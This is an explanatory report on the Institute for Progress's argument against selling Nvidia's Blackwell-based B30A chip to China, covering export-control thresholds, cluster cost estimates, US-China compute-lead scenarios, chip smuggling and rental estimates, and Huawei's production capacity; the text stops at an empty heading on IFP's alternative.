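# The Institute for Progress's case against selling Nvidia Blackwell chips to China

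## What was the B30A, and why was its sale to China in question?

The B30A is an AI chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, was preparing in 2025 for customers in China. Press reports described it as half of Nvidia's flagship, the B300, at about half the price. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The B30A was far too powerful to sell in China without a US government licence, and Nvidia lobbied for permission. On 25 October 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a report against the sale, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* Its main estimate was that approval could cut the American lead over China in AI computing power ("compute") from 31 times to less than four.

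### The Institute for Progress

IFP was founded in 2022, according to Giving Green's *Institute for Progress* (2025), a profile by one of its funders. It works on innovation policy, including immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and how governments fund science. Its website lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its backers, and states that it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. So neither Nvidia nor its competitors pay for the work. IFP does try to influence policy, though, by briefing congressional staff and assisting federal agencies, and it judges itself by how far it succeeds.

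Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist wrote the October report. Fist directs the Institute for Progress (IFP)'s work on emerging technology. Khan had the longest record in government. According to IFP, he was a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, a senior adviser to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and counselor to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department writes and enforces the chip rules. As counselor, he was the Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy.

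### Half a chip

A data-centre AI chip has two main parts. The processor dies are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the AI model and feed it to the dies very fast. The balance between the two matters because AI companies use chips for two jobs. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous body of data, and how long that takes depends mostly on the speed of the arithmetic. Running a finished model is called inference, and its speed depends more on how fast the memory delivers data.

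The B300 has two dies and eight memory stacks. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, giving it half the performance. IFP thought this design plausible because Nvidia would barely need to change its existing product and could shift production between the two chips as orders and licences came in.

The B30A has half the performance of the flagship B300, but IFP treated the two as roughly equivalent because AI companies train leading models on clusters of thousands of chips, and a company that cannot buy a B300 can buy two B30As. IFP put the reported price of a B300 at around $53,000 and that of a B30A at around $22,500, so two B30As would cost less than one B300. Extra servers and cabling would slightly more than offset that saving. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster of equal power, a premium that Chinese state subsidies could cover.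 Capping the power of each chip therefore does little if buyers can get as many as they like at a proportionate price.

### The limits in the export rules

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said they were meant to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military. BIS was worried about weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and mass surveillance, and about AI models that could help design or operate them. For chips above the limits, it would review applications to sell to China under a "presumption of denial".

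BIS's main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Most chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest result counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres, to catch chips that are small but very advanced.

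The strictest category in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is 5.92 or higher. A lower category covers less dense chips, and one of its thresholds is a TPP of 2,400.

Nvidia had designed earlier chips for China to stay within these limits. Its H20, a cut-down chip from the older Hopper generation, performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. The B30A far exceeded all of the limits.

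| Chip | TPP | B30A's TPP as a multiple | Sale to China in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 12.7 | By licence, in limited numbers |
| A100 | about 5,000 | 6 | Banned |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 1.9 | Banned |
| B30A | about 30,000 (reported) | 1 | Under discussion |

IFP wrote that the B30A exceeded the export threshold by more than 18 times, which is 30,000 divided by 1,600, the limit for a chip this dense. The figure is correct, but it is the most dramatic of the available comparisons. The B30A is a little over six times the 4,800 threshold, and the H20 was itself about one and a half times over 1,600 but fell outside the limits because of its low density. The comparison with the H20 is more useful, since that was the best American AI chip a Chinese company could legally buy. But the "12 times" figure in that comparison refers to arithmetic, and so to training, which was not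 the H20's strength.

### The H20 is stopped, released and taxed

TPP doesn't measure memory. When Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic to fit the rules, it kept the fast memory, so the chip trained models slowly but ran them about 20% faster than the banned H100. In *The H20 Problem*, published on 15 April 2025, Burga, Fist and Arushi Gupta of the Institute for Progress argued that this had become a gap in the controls, because AI developers had started to use inference to improve models as well as to serve customers. For instance, they used it to generate training data and to let a model reason at length before answering. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each, when China already had around a million.

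Because the H20 was under the performance limits, IFP cited the supercomputer end-use rule as legal grounds for stopping the shipments. This rule bars exporters from sending even much weaker chips to China if the buyer will put them in a "supercomputer", which the regulations define as a system capable of 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that threshold and fit in about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. To comply, the three companies would have had to split their order into nearly 500 separate clusters, but companies building AI data centres want to group their chips into large clusters.

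IFP had less evidence of past breaches. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. IFP calculated that a full training run on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, while DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had trained a model of about the same size in under two months. IFP concluded that Tencent had probably built a larger cluster of H20s than the rule allowed.

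That is an inference from how long a company would be willing to wait, and it is sensitive to the threshold. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, repeated the Tencent allegation in a July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He cited IFP but put the limit at roughly 4,550 H20s. His figure seems to differ from IFP's because of the number format. An H20 performs 74 trillion operations per second in Nvidia's abbreviated TF32 format but only 44 trillion in full 32-bit arithmetic. Under Moolenaar's limit, the big order still amounts to almost 300 supercomputers, so the argument from its size still holds. The case against Tencent looks weaker, because the lawful training run would take only about two to five months.

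The government restricted H20 sales to China before IFP published its report, so the report cannot have prompted the decision. On 9 April, the government told Nvidia that these sales would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia made this public on the 15th, and the Reuters reporters Nellis and Freifeld quoted IFP's report the same day in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The official reason, the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, matched IFP's. IFP then added a note saying the government had found that H20 exports violated the rule, which goes further than what Nvidia disclosed. Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, but later reported a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

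The ban lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume sales, and the administration gave two reasons. One was that the chip no longer mattered much. Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best", and Trump called it "obsolete". The other was trade with China. Lutnick told CNBC that the renewed sales were linked to an agreement on rare-earth magnets, according to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Nvidia argued that American technology could become the world's standard only if American companies were free to compete for customers, including Chinese ones.

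The H20 was only partly "obsolete." It belonged to an older generation and was weak at training, but it ran models better than a chip the US government still barred from sale to China. Moolenaar wrote that the H20 should instead be compared with the chips China could make itself in quantity, and he proposed a moving limit slightly above the level of current Chinese chips.

On 28 July, twenty former officials and policy analysts asked Lutnick to reverse course in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group. The signers included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Fist, for IFP. They cited *The H20 Problem* to argue that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. They also said that each H20 used up components and factory capacity that American buyers needed, and that China's military would end up using the chips.

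Lutnick did not reverse course. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. He told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down to 15%.

The arrangement never had much legal basis. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). There was still none by the spring of 2026. Nvidia also earned only about $60 million under the new licences after Chinese regulators turned against the H20, so the government's share would come to $9 million. On the $16 billion in orders from April, it would have been $2.4 billion.

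### The argument from precedent

The H20 deal brought in little, but it alarmed people who were thinking about Blackwell because they worried about the next request. When a government refuses to sell a chip on security grounds, its reason does not depend on what the buyer offers. Once it has lifted such a control in return for revenue or magnets, the buyer and the manufacturer know that the control is negotiable, and they can offer more for a more advanced chip.

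Before the 15% deal was announced, the signers of the July letter warned that loosening the H20 controls might "embolden China to seek additional access concessions", and that other countries needing licences might do the same. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, told the Associated Press that export controls "aren't bargaining chips" and called the deal a misuse of them. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the 15% charge on sales an export tax, which he considered unconstitutional, and said that using it to settle changes in export controls would risk national security for revenue.

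By October, China's regulators had told companies to stop buying the H20. IFP suggested that Beijing might be doing this to win access to the B30A in its coming negotiations with Washington, in which case approving the sale would reward the tactic. IFP also pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 had described denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security.

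The argument does not show that any particular chip is dangerous, and an official who sincerely thought the H20 obsolete would deny having traded away any security. A precedent also doesn't bind anyone. Scissors himself doubted that the arrangement would last, and the administration refused to allow sales of the B30A that November. But the critics had some basis for seeing a pattern. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the 15% deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell, according to Fortune. Current and former officials told The Wire China, for *Walling Off China* (2025), that export controls had become secondary to trade negotiations at the Commerce Department.

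Trump himself raised the possibility of selling China a weaker Blackwell on 11 August, the day he confirmed the H20 deal. He ruled out selling the full chip but told reporters he might agree to a version "enhanced-in-a-negative-way". He would "take 30% to 50% off of it", he said, as quoted in The Sun's *Trump considers allowing Nvidia to sell AI chips in China*. A B300 cut by 50% would be the B30A, while one cut by 30% would have a TPP of about 42,000, more than 17 times that of the H20.

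## How did IFP work out that sales would shrink the American lead?

The Institute for Progress made two calculations. It compared the cost of a large cluster of B30As with that of an equally powerful cluster of B300s, to show that Chinese companies could match American ones at a similar cost. It also added up the AI chips each country would get in 2026, with and without sales to China, and found that sales would cut the American lead from 31 times to less than four.

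### What a B30A cluster would cost

IFP compared clusters built from eight-chip servers. It assumed servers make up 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, the network between them 19% and energy 10%. It took these shares from the research group Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters used to train leading models.

A B30A cluster needs twice as many servers, but IFP expected each one to cost 55% as much, so the servers come to 1.1 times the price. Network costs rise with the number of chips, so they double. Energy falls to 0.8 times, because IFP assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server. The total is:

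(1.1 × 0.71) + (2 × 0.19) + (0.8 × 0.10) = 0.781 + 0.38 + 0.08 = 1.24

IFP rounded this to a premium of about 20% and called its inputs "high-level estimates". The chip prices came from press reports, and nobody had a price for a B30A server, so IFP inferred one from the previous generation. An H200 server cost about 10 times as much as a single H200, and a server of cut-down H20s cost about 13 times as much as a single H20. The H20 multiple is higher because the rest of the server costs about the same with either chip. Those multiples give $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. IFP also based its power figure on the H20 and H200.

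The premium is sensitive to these guesses. If a B30A server also cost only 10 times as much as its chip, the premium would fall to about 6%. If Nvidia charged exactly half the B300's price for a B30A, it would rise to about 38%. Even then, the B30A would be a bargain in China. IFP estimated that a dollar spent on it would buy 2.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Huawei's best chip.

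### Adding up each country's chips

To work out how sales would affect the American lead, IFP counted chips in B300-equivalents, weighting each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the export rules. An H100 counts as a little over a quarter of a B300.

IFP estimated that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, including chips they design and have made abroad. It first estimated that Nvidia's installed chips amounted to 3.34 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2025, and assumed this stock would grow to 2.3 times its size in a year, adding 4.34 million. Nvidia was using 63% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all these chips, so IFP divided the 4.34 million by 0.63 to include chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others.

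IFP estimated China's chip output at 167,000 by averaging two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and adding 50% for other Chinese chipmakers. It then assumed that American buyers would get 75% of the US-designed chips that did not go to China, and that partner countries would get the other 25%.

The rest depends on how many chips China gets and whether chipmakers can produce extra ones to meet Chinese demand. If they can, supply is elastic and American buyers lose nothing. If they can't, supply is inelastic, and every chip for China comes out of someone else's order. With inelastic supply and *x* million B300-equivalents going to China, the American lead is:

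0.75 × (6.89 − *x*) ÷ (0.167 + *x*)

With elastic supply, the top line stays at 0.75 × 6.89. Three of IFP's cases show how this works:

- **No exports and no smuggling.** American buyers get 5.17 million and China has only its own 0.167 million, a lead of 31 times.
- **China smuggles 4% of US-designed chips, with inelastic supply.** China gains 0.276 million, for a total of 0.443 million. American buyers get 4.96 million, a lead of 11.2 times.
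- **China buys 45% of all US-designed chips, with inelastic supply.** China has 3.27 million and American buyers 2.84 million, so China leads by 1.1 times.

| Scenario for 2026 | Share of planned US-designed chips going to China | Supply | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | Either | 31x |
| Ban, smuggling | 4% | Elastic | 11.7x |
| Ban, smuggling | 4% | Inelastic | 11.2x |
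| "Conservative" exports | 26% of Nvidia's (16% of all) | Elastic | 4.0x |
| "Conservative" exports | 26% of Nvidia's (16% of all) | Inelastic | 3.3x |
| "Baseline" exports | 45% of Nvidia's (28% of all) | Elastic | 2.4x |
| "Baseline" exports | 45% of Nvidia's (28% of all) | Inelastic | 1.7x |
| "Aggressive" exports | 45% of all | Elastic | 1.6x |
| "Aggressive" exports | 45% of all | Inelastic | China leads by 1.1x |

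IFP writes that China would get 31% of planned chips in the elastic "aggressive" case, but an American lead of 1.6 times requires that share to be 45%. The 31% is China's share of all chips after production has expanded to meet its orders.

In its headline, IFP compares the lead in the top row with the lead in the "conservative" rows, but much of the drop between them comes from smuggling rather than B30A sales. Smuggling 4% of the chips alone cuts the lead from 31 times to about 11. If smuggling would continue under a ban, the lead without sales is about 11, and "conservative" sales cut it to about a third of that, rather than to about a ninth of 31.

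### Testing the assumptions

The figure of 31 covers only the chips made in one year. IFP estimated that the United States had about five times China's installed AI supercomputer performance, based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China 15%. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and reported a similar ratio of about seven, with 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips.

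But new chips soon account for most of the total computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of the computing power of all those ever sold. If the installed stock was 75% American and 15% Chinese before 2026, a year of IFP's strict ban would raise the total American lead from five times to about 10, while a year of "conservative" sales with inelastic supply would reduce it to about four. These totals are a better measure of the choice than 31 and 3.3, and the difference between them is still large.

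IFP cited the same dataset for its assumption that American buyers get 75% of the chips not sold to China. But in the dataset, 75% is the American share of all chips, including China's. The American share excluding China's chips is 88%, which would raise the figure from 31 to 36. If this is a mistake, correcting it would strengthen IFP's case.

Doubling Chinese production to 334,000 would halve the 31-fold American lead under a strict ban, but would only reduce the 3.3-fold lead with sales to about 3, because most of China's new chips would then be American. Later estimates suggest that IFP's figure for Chinese production was somewhat low. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4%, while IFP's figures imply about 2.6%. Part of the difference is that Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while TPP also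 counts Blackwell's speed on 4-bit numbers. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, its output would still be only about 4% of Nvidia's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

IFP's weakest inputs are its assumptions about the share of chips China would buy. The 26% in its "conservative" case was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% in its "baseline" case came from the chipmaking equipment industry, where several companies earned well over 40% of their 2024 revenue from Chinese firms that were stockpiling. Applied to the much larger market of 2026, the conservative share means about 2.3 million B30As, which would cost $51 billion at the reported price. The baseline share would cost $88 billion. By comparison, the H20 orders that alarmed IFP in April 2025 were worth $16 billion.

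Demand did turn out to be large. IFP noted in a follow-up report that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those orders amount to about 530,000 B300-equivalents, or nearly half the "conservative" case.

All of IFP's export scenarios also assume that Washington would let Nvidia sell China as many chips as it wanted to buy, although the administration had approved the H20 only in limited quantities. IFP's formula also works for a quota. With inelastic supply and no smuggling, a quota of 1% of US-designed chips (about 138,000 B30As) would leave an American lead of 22 times. The lead would fall to just under 10 times at 5% and about five times at 10%, and China would draw level at about 41%. The danger IFP described therefore comes mainly from the number of chips sold, so an official who trusted the government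 to keep a quota small could accept IFP's arithmetic and still approve the B30A.

### Would chips for China come out of American orders?

IFP argued that sales could also leave American companies with fewer chips, because all advanced chips need the same memory, packaging and factory capacity. Two B30As use roughly as much of these as one B300. In the "conservative" case where supply does not grow to meet Chinese demand, China gains 1.13 million B300-equivalents, of which 0.85 million would have gone to American buyers and 0.28 million to partner countries.

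Making older chips wastes more of this capacity, because the same materials yield less performance. IFP later calculated that each H200 exported reduces production of the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, by 1.7 times the H200's processing performance.

In IFP's figures, displacement still causes the smaller part of the fall in the American lead, accounting for the difference between a lead of 4.0 times and one of 3.3 times. The rest of the fall happens because China has the chips, whether or not other buyers get fewer.

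The argument fails if chipmakers can expand in time, as IFP's elastic scenarios assume. It is also weak for chips that Nvidia has already made and can't easily sell elsewhere. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock when the Chinese orders came in, so only orders beyond that number required new production. If American companies run out of electricity or data-centre space before they run out of chips, a sale to China barely reduces the computing power they can use.

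IFP's second reason why supply might be inelastic is less convincing. Chinese customers who now rent chips from American cloud companies might buy their own instead, and the cloud companies would then need fewer. Those companies would lose business, but American AI developers would not lose any compute, because Chinese customers were already using the rented chips.

### How many chips does China smuggle?

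IFP based its 4% figure on an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who also co-wrote the IFP paper, had produced the estimate for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. IFP assumed that the chips were all H100s, equivalent to 37,000 B300s, or 4% of that year's production of US-designed AI chips. The same share of 2026 production is 276,000 B300-equivalents.

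The 4% is fairly close to later estimates for 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined an estimate of the chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of those on sale in China's grey market. The median was 280,000 chips for 2025, split roughly evenly between Blackwells and older chips. At IFP's average for Blackwell performance, that is about 136,000 B300-equivalents, or 3.7% of US-designed production that year. But Epoch's range is wide, from 110,000 to 751,000 chips, or about 1.5% to 10% of production, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If the share were 10%, the American lead under a ban would be about five times instead of 11.

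There are signs that smuggling grew in 2026. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Some of their evidence comes from public customs records. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so the gap means that many servers reach China through other countries. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

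Converting the gigawatt figure into B300-equivalents requires knowing which chips it covers, because newer chips do far more arithmetic per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which works out at one kilowatt each but doesn't show how much computing each can do. The dollar figure is easier to compare. At IFP's server prices, 276,000 B300s would cost about $18 billion, so the $11 billion visible in trade records is already more than half of what IFP assumed for the whole year.

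Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025 is roughly 3% of global compute, which would be about a third of China's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of smuggled chips as a share of the world's AI chips.

### The chips China rents

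IFP's totals for China leave out a larger source of compute, the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can rent in other countries. Such rentals were legal until the United States began restricting them in November 2026. In December 2025, for instance, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). IFP counted such chips as belonging to the United States or its partners.

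ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to count everything China could use by early 2026, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of compute | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
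| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from the needs of China's AI industry and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though with more guesswork. The figure for rented chips is the least certain in the table. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated it at between 670,000 and 9 million, probably near the bottom of that range. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies had available to rent. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judged that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's AI compute, compared with slightly more than half in ChinaTalk's table.

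ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to distant machines. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips is about 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. If Chinese companies rented the same share of the chips made in 2026, IFP's lead of 31 times would fall to about 10 without any smuggling, and to about six if IFP's figure of 4% were smuggled as well. B30A sales would still shrink the lead considerably, to about 2.5 times if China bought them on IFP's "conservative" assumptions and went on renting.

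## Would sales hold back Huawei, and would they help China's military?

Nvidia argues that refusing to sell chips to China helps Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. It says Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can use the money and experience to catch up. The Institute for Progress replied that Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, and that the Chinese government will find buyers for the chips Huawei does make, whatever the US allows Nvidia to sell.

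### The case for selling

In 2025 Jensen Huang said China was "right behind us" and "very, very close". Blablová and Rahman (2025) set out to test that claim in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. After the Trump administration blocked the B30A that November, Huang said that China "will win" the AI race, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. One of his reasons was cheap electricity. Chinese data centres get subsidised power, so they can afford to run less efficient domestic chips.

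Nvidia also wants developers to stay on its technology. Most of them write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes a lot of work. Once a Chinese lab has done that work, it has less reason to return to Nvidia.

Lost sales also leave Nvidia with less to spend on research. The company said US restrictions had taken $8 billion off its sales forecast for one quarter of 2025, according to Fortune. Huang estimated that China's AI chip market could reach $50 billion by 2026, about a quarter of what analysts then expected Nvidia to earn worldwide in a year. But Nvidia only loses that money if it could have made extra chips for China. If production is already at capacity, it can sell the same output elsewhere. The research argument and IFP's warning that American buyers would go short therefore can't both fully hold, because the first depends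 on Nvidia being able to make more chips and the second on it being unable to.

People outside the company have made a similar case. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that scarcity would push China to invest more in its own chips. It also noted that Huawei's phones and other devices are common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Future AI systems will split their work between such devices and data centres, it argued, so those countries may prefer Huawei data centres too, unless American chips are clearly better. It recommended selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable) chips".

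It is unclear whether the B30A would qualify. If IFP is right that two B30As can replace one B300 at a similar cost, selling China unlimited B30As would be close to selling it the best chips.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Huawei is short of both processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American and allied factories could make 35 to 38 times as many advanced processor dies as China in 2025, after adjusting for quality. IFP cited reports that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's Ascend chips worked, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Blackwell. Assuming yields of 12.5% for Ascend and 60% for Blackwell, it estimated the advantage in working dies at 170 to 180 times.

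That last figure depends heavily on the yields. Blablová and Rahman reported yields below 50% for SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, and 90% for TSMC on comparable technology. At those yields, the advantage would still be more than 60-fold.

Memory was the tighter limit. IFP expected China to make 2.2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. The two forecasts it used for Huawei's total output amounted to 1–2% of American production. The higher one, 160,000 B300-equivalents, came from Bloomberg. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies. IFP also doubted that China was making Ascend chips in volume, because every one that analysts had publicly taken apart contained TSMC dies and Korean memory that Huawei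 had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

Epoch AI's higher estimate for 2026 consists of about 1.5 million Ascend chips, with memory from several sources:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

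By total processing performance, that equals about 230,000 B300s, over 40% more than IFP's upper figure. IFP had not allowed for a chip like the 950PR. It wrote that all leading AI chips contain HBM, but Huawei designed the 950PR to work without it and to handle reading the user's prompt, the part of inference that needs the least memory speed.

IFP's forecast for Chinese memory looks closer, since 240,000 chips is not far from 275,000. The match is partly luck, because a 950DT needs only four stacks. Saif Khan, who co-wrote IFP's report, gave Epoch feedback on its study, so the study and the report aren't fully independent, but Epoch's estimate is the one less favorable to IFP.

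The 2026 figure may also be hard to repeat. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year. With Chinese HBM alone, it could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach about 11%.

Huawei's chips are also weaker. IFP expected the B30A to have 2.2 times the processing performance of the 910C. The 950 is slower still, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the B30A would have nearly four times its processing performance. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies because large ones are more likely to contain a defect, which matters more at a factory with low yields. But the 950DT can move data from memory as fast as the B30A could, at 4 terabytes per second, and Epoch assumes it costs around $20,000, close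 to the B30A's reported $22,500. On paper, Huawei already has a competitive chip for running models, though not for training them.

### Would Huawei lose customers?

Huawei seems to be selling every AI chip it makes, in which case it would lose few sales to Nvidia. It had sold out of the 910C by August 2026, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026), and Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. In September Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of Epoch's estimate of all 950DTs for the year.

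Huang was right about market share. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and he put its share at 50% in May 2025. By June 2026 Huawei and other Chinese companies had overtaken Nvidia there, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). But because China is badly short of chips, Huawei can lead the market there while making a small fraction of what Nvidia makes.

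IFP's supply argument considers how many chips Huawei sells but not their price. The Straits Times reported that Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight supplies of components. Huawei would have found it harder to raise the price if its customers could have ordered B30As instead. American sales could therefore cut Huawei's profits and research budget even if Huawei still sold every chip it made.

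IFP also argued that if Nvidia did threaten Huawei's sales, Beijing could reserve customers for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, as it did with those of the American memory maker Micron in 2023. Beijing has since gone further, telling data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). Bresnick calls this a portfolio approach, in which China builds up its own industry while its companies use the best foreign chips they can get. On that view, American sales don't make China dependent, because Beijing expects Washington to cut it off again and will subsidise its own chipmakers regardless.

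Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares this with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. For years China kept them out of domestic payments and put up with worse service while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. The comparison supports IFP's view that Beijing will protect Huawei, but it counts against IFP's prediction that China's restrictions on Nvidia would soon end or narrow because China needed the chips too badly. Beijing later kept out the H200 as well.

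If Beijing limits imports, IFP's larger export scenarios become less likely, because they assume that Chinese companies buy freely. Import limits and large exports are compatible only if Beijing protects demand for Huawei's small output and lets Nvidia supply the rest, which is roughly what IFP expected.

### Could sales slow Huawei's software?

Nvidia's case is stronger on software. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

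CANN could improve through use. When leading AI companies push chips to their limits, they find faults, which the chipmaker fixes and takes into account when designing its next chip. Nvidia has benefited from this for years. Epoch thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, because a shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to put up with CANN. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in Brookings' 2026 article, wrote that large purchases of the H200 "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and weaken the incentive to write software for Chinese chips. The B30A would have had a similar effect, especially on training, where Huawei is furthest behind.

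IFP's answer about supply doesn't address this, because Huawei could sell every chip it made and still learn less if its customers used Ascend chips for routine work and kept their best engineers working with Nvidia's. Beijing's refusal of the H200 also suggests that Chinese officials take the effect seriously.

It is less clear how much the sales would add. Chinese labs already train largely on Nvidia chips that they own, smuggle or rent abroad, so they still rely heavily on CUDA even without the B30A. Using the sales to slow CANN further would also give China much more computing power. In IFP's "conservative" case, China would gain 1.13 million B300-equivalents in a year, about five times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

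Sales could also help Chinese companies compete abroad. IFP warned that Chinese cloud providers would use American chips to win customers from American competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations found no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated, and attributed this mainly to the shortage of chips.

### IFP's alternative

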